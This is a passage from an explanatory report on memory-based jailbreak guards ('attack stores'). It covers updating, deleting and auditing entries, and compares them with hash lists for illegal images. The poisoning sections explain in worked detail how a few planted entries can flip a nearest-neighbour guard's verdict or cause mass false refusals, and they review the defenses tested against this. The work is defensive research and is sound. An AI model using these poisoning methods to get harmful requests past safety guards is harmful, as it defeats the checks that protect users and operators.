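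Adapters make little sense for an attack store. Zhao and colleagues consider collections of hundreds of millions of documents, which take days to process, whereas even kNNGuard's larger test bank took only minutes. An operator can build the new version of a store alongside the old one, test it and then switch over completely, so the guard never compares embeddings from two encoders.

Resetting the thresholds takes more care. If one encoder gives unrelated texts a similarity of about 0.1 and another gives them about 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 that worked with the first would block nearly everything with the second. Other settings depend on the encoder too, such as the cosine distance of 0.15 below which Membrane treats two cells as duplicates. kNNGuard uses the language model's hidden states as embeddings, so replacing that model has the same consequences.

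A mismatch might not be obvious. If the guard uses a similarity threshold, every similarity could fall below it, and attacks would get through unnoticed. A guard that uses a weighted vote could still produce scores near 0 or 1, which would seem confident despite the mismatch.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed this kind of confident failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from their embeddings, then added random noise to new embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

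Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a change of about 2%, or one degree, but their formula for random noise implies a turn of about 31 degrees. Noise of 0.02 in each of the embedding's 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. The researchers also didn't test a real model update. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can hide a failure, but it is weak evidence that small updates cause one.

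Operators could catch an accidental mixture of encoders by embedding a few stored attacks again and confirming that each has a similarity of almost exactly 1 to its own entry. Choosing new thresholds still requires labeled examples.

### Merging and deleting entries

A store that saves every reported attack soon fills with near-copies. In Piet and colleagues' simulated data, each template appears about 39 times on average. Exact duplicates don't affect a threshold match, but they can distort a vote. Suppose an input's neighbors are a benign example at a distance of 0.10 and an attack at 0.20. Their weights are 10 and 5, so the score is 5/15, or 0.33, and the guard admits the input at a threshold of 0.5. If the store holds four copies of the attack because people reported it four times, the score is 20/30, or 0.67, and the guard blocks the same input.

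Merging the copies into one entry solves this, but entries that only look alike may cover different variants. When Choi and colleagues gave Membrane more examples of a strategy already in its store, it tended to merge them into an existing cell instead of creating another. This keeps the store small, but each update replaces the old text and could remove a condition that still mattered. The store is also limited to 200 cells, so once it is full, it can't add a cell for a new attack until it deletes an old one.

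Deleting an old attack from the store can make it work again. The guard may have relied on that one entry to block it, and the attacker's text is probably still on a website somewhere. An entry's age is a poor reason to delete it. So is a long period without a match, since attackers may have stopped using the attack because the guard blocks it. Even if the protected model now refuses the attack by itself, its replacement might not. Membrane deletes a cell only when it has misled the guard, regardless of the cell's age.

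Before deleting an entry, an operator could remove it from a test copy of the store and try several variants of the attack against the guard and the current model. If the variants still fail, another entry or the model's own training probably covers them. Archiving the entry is safer than erasing it, because the operator can restore it in seconds if the attack returns or a new model is vulnerable to it.

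### Forgetting in trained guards

Trained classifiers can lose old knowledge without anybody deleting it, because training on new attacks changes the same weights that hold what the classifier learned about earlier ones. Sangfor's guard largely avoided this. These are its ordinary F1 scores on five threats, from Ming and colleagues:

| Threat | Just after the guard learned it | After the sixth update |
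|---|---:|---:|
| Classical Chinese | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gambling | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role play | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The guard still recognizes old threats because Sangfor keeps 50–70% of the samples generated for each threat and trains every new version on all the samples it has kept. This archive shares some of a store's problems. It keeps growing, and if Sangfor discarded an old threat's samples, the next version might no longer recognize that threat.

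Sangfor's release rule also allows gradual forgetting. Each update can lower the score on an earlier threat by up to 5 points, so small losses could add up. They didn't in the first six updates, but comparing each version with the best score so far would be safer.

AdaptiveGuard makes small updates to its existing weights instead of retraining from scratch. Yang and colleagues trained it on ten attacks in sequence, and its F1 on ordinary prompts varied by only about 0.4 points. This shows that it retained its original training, but not that it could still recognize the first attack after learning the tenth.

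Adding an entry to a store can change the verdict on an old attack, even though the other entries stay intact. If an operator saves a harmless question as a benign example, it may outvote a nearby stored attack. Retesting old attacks after each change would reveal this, but the test has to use variants that aren't in the store. An exact copy of a stored attack always matches its own entry at a distance of zero, so the guard would probably pass the test even if it had stopped recognizing every reworded version.

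## Can attackers poison the store?

An operator can accidentally weaken a guard by saving one badly chosen entry. An attacker who can add entries to the store can do this deliberately, which researchers call poisoning. A handful of planted entries can change a guard's verdict on a particular input, however large the store is. But in the most direct test on an attack store so far, poisoning hardly helped attacks get through and mostly made the guard refuse innocent requests.

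### Who can add entries, and why

Ordinary users have the easiest access. A store that learns online creates entries from the inputs it receives, and a service may also let users report refusals they think were wrong. Anyone with an account can therefore influence what the store learns, although the operator's software still controls what gets saved.

Public sources are a less obvious way to poison the store. Operators often fill it from datasets, forums and research papers. Almost anyone can publish a collection of supposed jailbreaks, and they don't need to use the operator's service to do it.

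The most powerful attacker can write to the database directly. This attacker could be an employee, or an intruder who exploits a badly configured server. Entries added this way bypass every check that the guard's software applies to new entries.

An attacker may add entries that present attack-like text as benign, to get harmful requests past the guard. The attacker may instead add entries that present harmless text as an attack, so that the guard refuses innocent requests. A rival could use these refusals to make a service useless for a whole subject. If the refusals draw many complaints, the operator may also loosen the threshold for everyone, which lets real attacks through.

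The design of the store affects which of these aims is realistic. If a guard stores only attacks and blocks any request close to one, a new entry can never make it more permissive. To get a request through, an attacker would have to delete or alter entries, or provoke the operator into changing the threshold. Storing benign examples as well helps reduce false refusals, but it also lets attackers plant an entry that makes the guard more likely to admit their request.

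Both aims are older than language models. In 2006, researchers studied programs that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms by looking for patterns shared by suspicious network traffic. They showed that an attacker could spoil the signatures by mixing decoy traffic into the material these programs learned from. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from labeled email, could make it reject so much legitimate mail that it became useless.

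### A few entries near one input

An attacker can influence a kNN guard by planting very few entries, even four in a store of 10,000 (0.04%). The guard uses only the k entries closest to the input, and the attacker can choose where to put the planted ones.

Take a guard with k = 13 and a simple majority vote. A harmful request arrives, and its neighbors are 10 attacks and 3 benign examples, so the guard blocks it comfortably. Now the attacker plants entries labeled benign very close to that request. Each one pushes the most distant neighbor out of the 13. In the worst case, every neighbor pushed out is an attack:

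| Planted entries | Attack votes | Benign votes | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | block |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | block |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | block |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | block |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | admit |

If the three benign neighbors were the most distant, they would drop out first and the attacker would need seven entries. Seven are always enough if they are close enough, because they form a majority of the 13 neighbors whatever else the store contains, even a million sound entries on other subjects.

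The vote counts an honest correction and a planted entry the same. Raising k makes poisoning harder, but the operator then needs more examples to teach the guard a new attack.

A weighted vote like the one in kNNGuard can be easier to flip, sometimes with a single entry. Suppose all 13 neighbors are at a distance of 0.2, so each has a weight of 5. The attacker plants one benign entry at a distance of 0.02, which has a weight of 50, and it displaces one attack. The nine remaining attacks have a total weight of 45 out of 110, for a score of 0.41, and a guard with a threshold of 0.5 admits the request.

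Research on general agent memory shows the same effect. This kind of memory holds an assistant's records of earlier work rather than past attacks, but the assistant also searches it by similarity. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded 62% of the time with a single planted entry among 23,000.

By the same logic, correct entries near an input should protect it. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an assistant that answers questions about medical records with the help of up to three similar past queries. The attacker tried to make it look up the wrong patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question. With a small Llama model, the rate fell from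 53% to zero. The test used only one pair of patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### A guarantee for the vote

The worst case in the table matches a theorem. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that the verdict on an input can't change as long as the number of poisoned entries e satisfies

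$$e\le\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

Here s_a is the number of votes for the winning label, s_b is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding up. (The full version has a small extra term for breaking ties, but 13 votes between two labels can't tie.) For a vote of 10 to 3, half the difference is 3.5, which rounds up to 4, so the guard can tolerate three poisoned entries, whether the attacker added, removed or altered them.

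A unanimous vote of 13 to 0 tolerates six poisoned entries, but a vote of 7 to 6 tolerates none. This is a serious limit for a guard, because an attacker who can reword a request many times will look for a version that splits the neighbors almost evenly. The theorem also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, even if it was already wrong.

The proof is also limited to designs that give every neighbor one equal vote, so it doesn't cover kNNGuard. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the encoder. Jia and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with k set to 5,000, far more neighbors than a bank of 100 prompts can supply. They also found that a larger k lowers accuracy when there is no attack, so an operator can't simply raise it.

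### What poisoning did to Membrane

Membrane's guard is a language model that reads the retrieved cells along with the request. It doesn't take a vote, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply, and only an experiment can show how the guard behaves.

Choi and colleagues filled the store from 80 clean pairs of HarmBench prompts, then added poisoned cells at rates of 10% and 20%. They tested two attackers. The first controlled the feedback that Membrane learns from but couldn't see inside the system, and everything it planted had to pass through the usual steps for writing a cell. The second knew the exact format of the cells and wrote them straight into the store.

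Each aim had its own test, with its own clean baseline. "Low weight" refers to a repair that ranks unchecked cells far down in the search:

| Attacker's access | Poison rate | Aim: refusals. False refusals | Aim: admit attacks. Attack success | Aim: admit attacks. False refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (clean store) | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback only | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
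| Feedback only | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writing | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writing | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Direct writing, low weight | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Direct writing, low weight | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

In the worst result, an attacker who could write to the store made the guard refuse 32.1% of innocent requests, about three times as many as before. Attempts to get attacks through had almost no effect. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 240 prompts, in which case the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is one extra prompt. The clearest effect of the 20% feedback attack was again on false refusals, which nearly doubled even though the attacker was trying to make the guard more lenient.

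Choi and colleagues explain this by how the guard uses a retrieved cell, which it treats as background without being bound by the cell's verdict. A planted cell may label a certain kind of request as fine, but the guard still sees the harmful request itself. Developers also train most language models to be careful, so I suspect a false warning sways them more than a false reassurance does. A guard that decides by vote lacks this protection, because a planted benign entry counts as much as a planted attack.

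The result on attack success may also make the defense look somewhat better than it is. The harmful prompts in the poisoning test were probably easy to recognize, since only 2.1% of attacks succeeded with the clean store, compared with up to 22.3%, depending on the method, in Membrane's main HarmBench tests. A false reassurance might do more damage with a persuasive request that the guard is already unsure about.

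The retrieval critic, the model that discards irrelevant cells before the guard sees them, gave only partial protection, removing 35–44% of the directly written cells that the search returned. The paper reports that at most 9.2% of searches returned planted cells, yet false refusals rose by 21 points. Unless the planted cells also did harm in some other way, the 9.2% is more likely the share of retrieved cells that were planted. With five cells per query, up to 46% of queries could then have retrieved a planted cell.

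### Why the low weight worked

The repair relies on provenance, a record of where each entry came from. Membrane ranks cells by similarity multiplied by a weight. Ordinary cells have a weight of 1, and the repaired version gave unvetted cells a weight of 0.1. With this change, the search never returned a planted cell, and both error rates went back to roughly their clean levels.

The formula shows how drastic this is. Membrane rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1:

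$$\text{score}=w\times\frac{1+\cos(x,m)}{2}$$

An unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A vetted cell unrelated to the request, with a cosine of 0, scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and ranks above it. With this setting, every unvetted cell, including honest ones, is effectively disabled until somebody approves it. This protects the store from poisoning, but the operator loses the store's quick updates.

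By default, the repair does not stop an attacker who works through feedback, because cells that come through the normal learning process get the full weight of 1. An operator could lower the weight of those cells too, but when Membrane revises an existing cell, the new text keeps the old weight, so a poisoned revision of a trusted cell would still be trusted. Someone who can write to the database might also be able to change the weights, unless the operator protects them separately.

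Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who can write to the store and also knows the guard's instructions. Such an attacker could write a cell's conditions for allowing a request so that they exploit those instructions. This is the attacker most likely to turn poisoning into successful jailbreaks, and they leave the problem to access control and monitoring.

### Checking entries on the way in and on the way out

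Researchers have tested more defenses on general agent memory than on attack stores. Agent memory holds facts, preferences and instructions, so the results only suggest what might work for a guard.

The simplest defense is to have a language model screen entries for signs of poison, either before they are stored or when a search retrieves them. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested both checks on a prototype memory system with 360 attacks of six types. The planted entry influenced the assistant's answer in 60% of cases without a check, 15% with a check on writing, and 18% with a check on recall. On the type of attack that each version handled worst, the figures were 75%, 32% and 35%.

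Screening can also discard good entries. When Goel and colleagues used a similar check on new entries to enforce users' privacy rules, it discarded about 16% of those it should have kept.

Sharma argues that no filter of this kind can be guaranteed to work. The proof covers filters that apply a fixed rule to the content of an entry and the query. It assumes that an attacker can always write fluent, on-topic text that passes the rule and contains a false claim. In Sharma's tests, three simple filters, including a list of forbidden words, stopped none of these attacks. This doesn't contradict the 85% in *HEAMS*, because a filter can stop most attacks in practice and still have no guaranteed worst case. The argument is stronger for an attack store, because checking whether an entry has the right label is the same job as judging the input, so a filter will tend to fail on the inputs the guard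 already finds difficult.

Sharma's alternative starts with signatures. When an entry arrives by the approved route, the server computes a tag from its content and a secret key. At recall, the system ignores any entry without a valid tag. Someone who breaks into the database without the key can't produce a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. A signature would also protect Membrane's weights if the tag covered them.

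A signature shows how an entry got in and nothing about whether it is true. A malicious user who goes through the normal route gets a valid tag like everyone else. To limit the damage, Sharma's system retrieves 20 entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times, a judge labels each answer, and the majority label wins. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, a draw avoids it with a probability of 15/20, or 75%. The attacker needs at least three bad draws out of five:

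$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\;0.75^{\,5-i}\approx 10.4\%$$

That is an upper limit on the attack's success rate, and Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials. The protection weakens quickly as poisoned entries are added. The same calculation gives a limit of about 40% with two poisoned entries among the 20, and about 68% with three. Every query also requires five answers and five judgments. Membrane takes 13 seconds to reach one verdict, so five in a row would take about a minute.

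### Deciding what each source may do

Refusing everything from untrusted sources is safe but wasteful. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, propose giving each stored statement only as much authority as its source deserves. A statement from a web page can count as a report of what the page says, but never as the user's own preference or permission. The system checks this again at recall, when it knows what the assistant wants to use the statement for. The paper compares it with several defenses, including TMA-NM, a stricter one also based on provenance. The ranges cover four language models:

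| Defense | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests to remember something that worked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks on most models, but it also made the assistant forget nearly everything its user had asked it to remember. An attack store with equally strict rules would be hard to poison but also slow to add new attacks.

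A guard could borrow the idea of graded authority. A user's complaint about a refusal might count as evidence that somebody considered the request harmless, which is enough to queue it for review. Only a staff member's approval would let the request count in favor of admitting similar ones. For agent memory, *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests rewriting a suspicious record at recall to keep the useful part, then assessing the new version before the agent sees it.

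### Automatic or human admission

*GuardrailAgent* describes a guard that prioritizes speed. It searches a public platform for datasets with jailbreak-related titles, ranks them by signs of popularity such as likes and downloads, and copies the prompts into the store without human review. It also automatically summarizes new research papers on jailbreaks. If a prompt gets past the input check but a second check finds the model's answer harmful, the prompt becomes a candidate for the store.

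Starting from an empty store and using only its own feedback, *GuardrailAgent* went from catching 3% of jailbreaks to catching 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. But likes and downloads measure how much attention a dataset gets, and people can inflate them. An attacker who made a dataset look popular could get harmless text into the store labeled as jailbreaks, without contacting the operator.

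Something like this has already happened without an attacker. The guard refused 1.6% of 1,000 benign requests, and the paper traces two of these refusals to their stored matches. A request for a simple coding exercise for interns matched a stored "jailbreak" that tells the model to act as a coding mentor. A request for a one-day tour of Rome matched a prompt about planning a trip. Both stored prompts come from a well-known public collection of jailbreaks, but neither looks like an attack. The paper tests attackers who reword their prompts or add instructions aimed at the guard, but not attackers who poison the store.

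Sangfor, by contrast, has its staff confirm every new threat before the system learns anything from it, as Ming and colleagues report. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar rule for a guard that works from a written list of permitted and forbidden intentions. New attacks and suspected errors can start an investigation, but they never change the active policy automatically. The developers also separate the examples that suggest a change from those that test it, and keep all variants from one attack campaign in the same set, so that a campaign can't both prompt a change and make it look successful.

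Human review can also fail. If staff approve a misleading batch of examples, Sangfor's system turns it into thousands of training samples.

An operator can handle attack and benign entries differently, because a false attack entry makes the system refuse harmless requests, while a false benign entry can let something harmful through. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, it may make sense to let new attack entries take effect at once and hold benign ones until someone has checked them. The operator of a general chatbot with millions of harmless users might prefer to review both.

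### Poisoned stores and poisoned training data

Attackers can also poison trained classifiers, because these learn from the same reports and public datasets. In one form of poisoning, called a backdoor, the attacker plants training examples that teach the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

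It isn't clear whether an attack store or a trained guard is easier to poison. Jia and colleagues compared nearest neighbors with two defenses that train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. One poisoned example changes at most one vote among nearest neighbors, but it can corrupt two or more of the trained classifiers. Nearest neighbors could therefore guarantee higher accuracy for the same amount of poison. But that result depends on using thousands of neighbors. A single classifier trained on all the data may also behave differently from either defense. Nobody seems to have planted the same entries in an attack store and in the training data of a comparable guard.

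Poisoning is easier to clean up in a store of separate examples than in a trained classifier. Each planted example is a separate record, and its effect ends when the operator deletes it. In a store of lessons, poison can be harder to isolate if it has altered an existing lesson. With a trained classifier, the operator has to find the poisoned examples in the training data, if that data still exists, and then retrain. The new version learns again from any the operator missed.

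## Can people inspect and correct what the store knows?

People can read most attack stores, and an operator can usually delete an entry in seconds. It is harder to tell which entries caused a decision, and harder still to be sure that deleting one removes all its effects. The answers depend on how the guard uses its entries:

| | Threshold match | Vote among neighbors | Language model that reads entries |
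|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read an entry? | Yes, if the store keeps the text | Yes, if the store keeps the text | Yes |
| Can a person trace a decision to entries? | Yes, to those above the threshold | Yes, to the neighbors and their weights | Only by experiment |
| Can the operator delete an entry? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has merged with another |
| Does deletion undo its effect? | Not if another entry is also close enough | On the vote, but not on entries saved because of it | Unclear until somebody reruns the decision |

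### Neighbors as an explanation

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed explaining a many-layered neural network's decision about an input by finding its neighbors, the training examples that the network represents most like that input. They credit Caruana and colleagues with an earlier version for single-layer networks. Their method finds neighbors at each layer. If most of these neighbors have the predicted label at every layer, the training data supports the prediction. The neighbors are ordinary inputs, such as pictures, so a person can look at them and judge whether they are sensible grounds for the decision.

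In a guard that takes a plain vote, the neighbors fully determine the verdict once the encoder has placed the input, but they don't show why the encoder placed it there. If a question about casino security lands among card-cheating attacks, a reviewer might blame the shared vocabulary, but the cause could be something else, such as length. In Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, length alone put long harmless prompts far from short harmless ones.

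kNNGuard is also harder to explain than a plain vote, because each of its ten votes may have different neighbors. An entry can also slightly change a score without being one of the neighbors, since kNNGuard standardizes hidden states using averages over the whole bank.

Papernot and McDaniel report that neighbors were intuitive and useful for understanding a network's failures, but they acknowledge that interpretability is hard to evaluate because the evaluation involves people. To test whether neighbors help people find a guard's mistakes, researchers could give moderators a mix of correct and mistaken refusals, show the neighbors to half of the moderators, and compare how many mistakes each group finds. The neighbors might even mislead moderators, since someone who sees an honest question beside five real attacks could assume it is an attack too.

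### When a language model reads the entries

Membrane's cells are plain text, but its verdicts also depend on the guard model's instructions and training. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the same model refused some benign prompts even without a store, so some refusals are not caused by any entry.

An operator can test whether an entry mattered by removing it and running the decision again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs. Suppose Membrane refuses a criminologist's honest question about ivory markets, and the operator gets these invented results:

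| Cells that the guard model reads | Refusals in 10 runs |
|---|---:|
| All retrieved cells | 9 |
| All except the cell about illegal ivory sales | 8 |
| All except a cell about fake research projects | 9 |
| All except both of those | 1 |
| None | 1 |

Either cell is enough to cause the refusal, so removing only one makes almost no difference. An operator who tested cells one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If the guard had refused nine times without any cells, the cause would be the model or its instructions, and deleting cells would not help.

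To measure what a cell contributed to this decision, the operator can remove it from the guard model's prompt. Removing it from the store instead shows the effect of a real deletion, because the next-closest cell then takes its place among the 15 that Membrane retrieves. Testing 15 cells separately, with ten runs each, would take about half an hour at Membrane's usual speed, which is reasonable for a disputed refusal but too slow to do routinely.

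### Correcting one mistake

Suppose a user asks how casinos catch card cheats, and a guard with a similarity threshold of 0.80 blocks the question. The operator looks up the closest entries and finds two, A and B, above the threshold. Before deleting anything permanently, the operator tries both deletions on a copy of the store and retests reworded versions of past attacks. These are the invented similarities and verdicts:

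| Input | A | B | C | Current verdict | Without A | Without A and B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Question about catching cheats | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 | block | block | admit |
| Reworded copy of attack A | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.66 | block | admit | admit |
| Attack that combines A and B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 | block | block | admit |
| Reworded copy of attack B | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.58 | block | block | admit |
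| Reworded copy of attack C | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.91 | block | block | block |

Deleting A lets one attack through and doesn't help the user, because B also blocks the question. Deleting both entries lets the question through, but also three of the four attacks.

A and B are genuine attacks, so the operator should probably keep them and correct the mistake another way. If the guard also uses benign examples, the operator can add the question to them. If it stores only attacks, narrower entries might separate the attacks from the question. ActiveFence flags a stored fragment for audit or replacement if it matches a disproportionate number of benign prompts. Its store also leaves out patterns that other detectors already catch, so deleting a sound entry there would probably let through attacks that nothing else catches. Each alternative to deletion needs the same retest as a deletion.

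Deletion is the right correction when the entry itself is wrong. For example, GuardrailAgent had stored an ordinary trip-planning prompt as a jailbreak, which made it refuse a request for a tour of Rome.

Deleting a mislabeled entry may not undo all its effects. Suppose an online guard blocks a harmless question because of a mislabeled entry, then saves the question as a new attack. Deleting the original entry leaves the saved question in the store, where it will keep blocking similar ones. To find such entries, the operator needs a record of which earlier entries influenced each new label. Deletion also can't reverse past refusals or any penalties users received because of them.

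### Lists of known illegal images

For years, websites have used stores of past examples to find copies of illegal images. They compare files by their hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from each file. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches similar images, much as a threshold on embeddings catches reworded attacks.

Two of the main lists cover child sexual abuse, one run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, and the other by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit whose members are technology companies, runs a database of terrorist and violent extremist content.

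The IWF and GIFCT differ in who adds entries. At the IWF, trained assessors view every image before it joins the list, including images from a UK government database, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025. GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Member companies add hashes of content they find on their own services, and GIFCT can add others. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules, so removal isn't automatic.

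NCMEC's list has had an unusually complete audit. Nine moderators from Concentrix (2024), a company that provides content moderation, checked all 538,922 images and videos twice against the US legal definition. They found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100:

- 50 did not meet the definition.
- Five were cartoons or anime that did not meet it either.
- Two were damaged videos that would not play.
- Two showed a person who could have been a child or an adult.

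NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 in less than five business days.

The error rate is very low, but the moderators worked fast. They completed nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks and spent only 40–65% of their working time on reviewing. If all nine worked eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds per item, and most of the items were videos. That may be enough to recognize flagrant material, but probably not to settle a doubtful case. The moderators also used NCMEC's own review system and protocols, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, and they were asked to agree or disagree with a judgment NCMEC had already made.

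The audit also measured only whether the entries belonged on the list, not how often a perceptual hash matches an innocent picture or how much illegal material the list lacks. In the casino example, both A and B would have passed this kind of audit.

In the IWF's daily work, quality checkers intervene in 8–10% of decisions, mostly over technical errors, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022). A retired High Court judge led the inspection at the request of the IWF's board. The inspectors found that age was especially hard to judge, since a 14-year-old can easily look 18. The IWF's rate isn't comparable with NCMEC's, because the IWF counts corrections to staff decisions, while the Concentrix audit counted items that should not have been on the finished list.

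GIFCT gives no error rate in its account of the database. Members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes by the end of 2025, and they nearly always agreed with the entry. But members choose which hashes to comment on, so their agreement is weak evidence about the other 98%.

Correcting a mistake in these lists can also take more than one deletion, because a single item may have several hashes. GIFCT's 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, an average of about six per item. The IWF's hashes in one common format are also available through NCMEC's platform, according to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, so a correction has to reach both the IWF's list and NCMEC's platform.

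### Appeals and outside inspection

Appeals have revealed little about errors in these lists. When the inspectors visited the IWF in 2022, nobody had ever used its procedure for appealing against a takedown. This may be because takedowns are rarely wrong, but people may also not know which organization was behind a removal, and few would want to dispute an accusation of this kind. A human rights audit published by the IWF in 2014 concluded that courts can also review its decisions, even though it is a private body.

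The people most likely to need an appeal may have the least power to make one. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect marginalized groups, such as Muslims and speakers of minority languages. It adds that small platforms have less capacity to review the material behind a shared hash.

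Outsiders can rarely inspect the contents. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is usually a crime, so the Concentrix moderators passed background checks and worked inside NCMEC's secure facility. GIFCT gives access only to member companies that have completed an information-sharing agreement.

Openness can also help people get around a system. The consultancy BSR raised this risk when advising the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on a program for sharing warning signs of child abuse. BSR suggested giving a select group more information than the public. An operator of an attack store could similarly give an independent auditor full access and publish only the error rates and the number of entries added and removed.

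In the UK, some of these checks are becoming part of regulation. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) covers hash lists of intimate images that people share without consent. Under this draft from the UK's communications regulator, a company should do the following:

- Review the content the first time it matches a hash that nobody had verified before upload.
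- Take reasonable steps to remove a hash if it turns out not to represent illegal content.
- Review the balance between missed images and false matches at least every six months, and keep a written record of how it chose that balance.

The draft also distinguishes a wrong entry from a wrong match. If a listed perceptual hash matches an innocent picture, the company can conclude from the picture alone that the listed hash is wrong only if the picture's hash is identical to it. Otherwise, the listed image may be illegal and just look similar to the innocent one. An operator who deletes a stored attack because it resembled a harmless question makes the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

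### The cost of keeping the text

People can check an entry only if the operator keeps its text, but stored prompts may contain names, medical details or confidential work. ActiveFence says new attack patterns can come from customer interactions. Benign examples may be a greater privacy risk, because many come from ordinary users who don't know the operator has kept their prompts.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. To comply, an operator has to find every copy of the data, including copies in backups, test sets and lessons that a model wrote from the original prompt.

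Deleting the text and keeping only its embedding may not protect the user. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that a trained model could exactly reconstruct 92% of 32-token texts from their embeddings. Longer prompts are probably harder to recover in full, but operators should still treat their embeddings as sensitive.

Deleting the text also makes the store harder to check. GIFCT's members delete the original content when their retention periods end, to comply with privacy laws, and may then remove its hash as well. If they keep the hash, they can no longer check it against the original. An operator that stored only embeddings would likewise be unable to check them against the original text.

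As a compromise, the operator can keep the disguise from a jailbreak but replace the user's request with an invented one. This removes much of the personal detail and preserves the technique. It also changes the embedding, so the operator has to check that the new entry still catches variants of the original attack.

A leaked attack store could also help attackers. Its entries include inputs that have worked, which attackers could try on models with weaker guards. If the guard uses a public encoder, an attacker could privately compare a request with the stored entries and reword it until its similarity score fell below the threshold. Entries from public datasets give attackers few inputs they couldn't already find, but still reveal what the guard covers.

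Hash lists reveal less if they leak. GIFCT (2025) described its hashes as extremely difficult to turn back into the original material, but called this impossible in its next annual report. The earlier wording is safer, because someone may later find a way to do it. Even without recovering an image, someone with the hashes could test whether an altered copy would still match. In its draft, Ofcom sensibly asks companies to secure their hash databases against unauthorized access and interference.

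### What an auditor can check in a trained classifier

An auditor can compare and test successive versions of a trained classifier, and can read its training data if the developer has kept it. Connecting a particular decision to particular examples is much harder.

A reviewer can test a stored entry's effect by removing it and rerunning the decision. To do the same for a classifier's training example, they would have to retrain the classifier without it. Each retraining would take about six hours for Sangfor's guard, and random differences between training runs could hide the effect of one example among thousands. Methods called influence functions estimate this effect without retraining, but they can be unreliable for large networks.

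Papernot and McDaniel's neighbor search is a partial alternative because it works on a network that a developer has already trained. The developer can show a reviewer the training examples that the classifier represents most similarly to the disputed input. These neighbors decide the prediction in Papernot and McDaniel's method, but an ordinary classifier doesn't use them, so for that classifier they are only clues to which training data might be responsible. The search also requires keeping the training data, which carries the same privacy risks as keeping an attack store.

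This difference matters when a system has to find new material. According to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the UK government put draft codes before Parliament in November 2026 that recommend technology to detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, alongside hash matching for known ones. A reviewer can catch a wrong hash match by comparing the picture with the listed original, if somebody still has it. A newly detected image has no listed original, so the reviewer has to judge the picture on its own.
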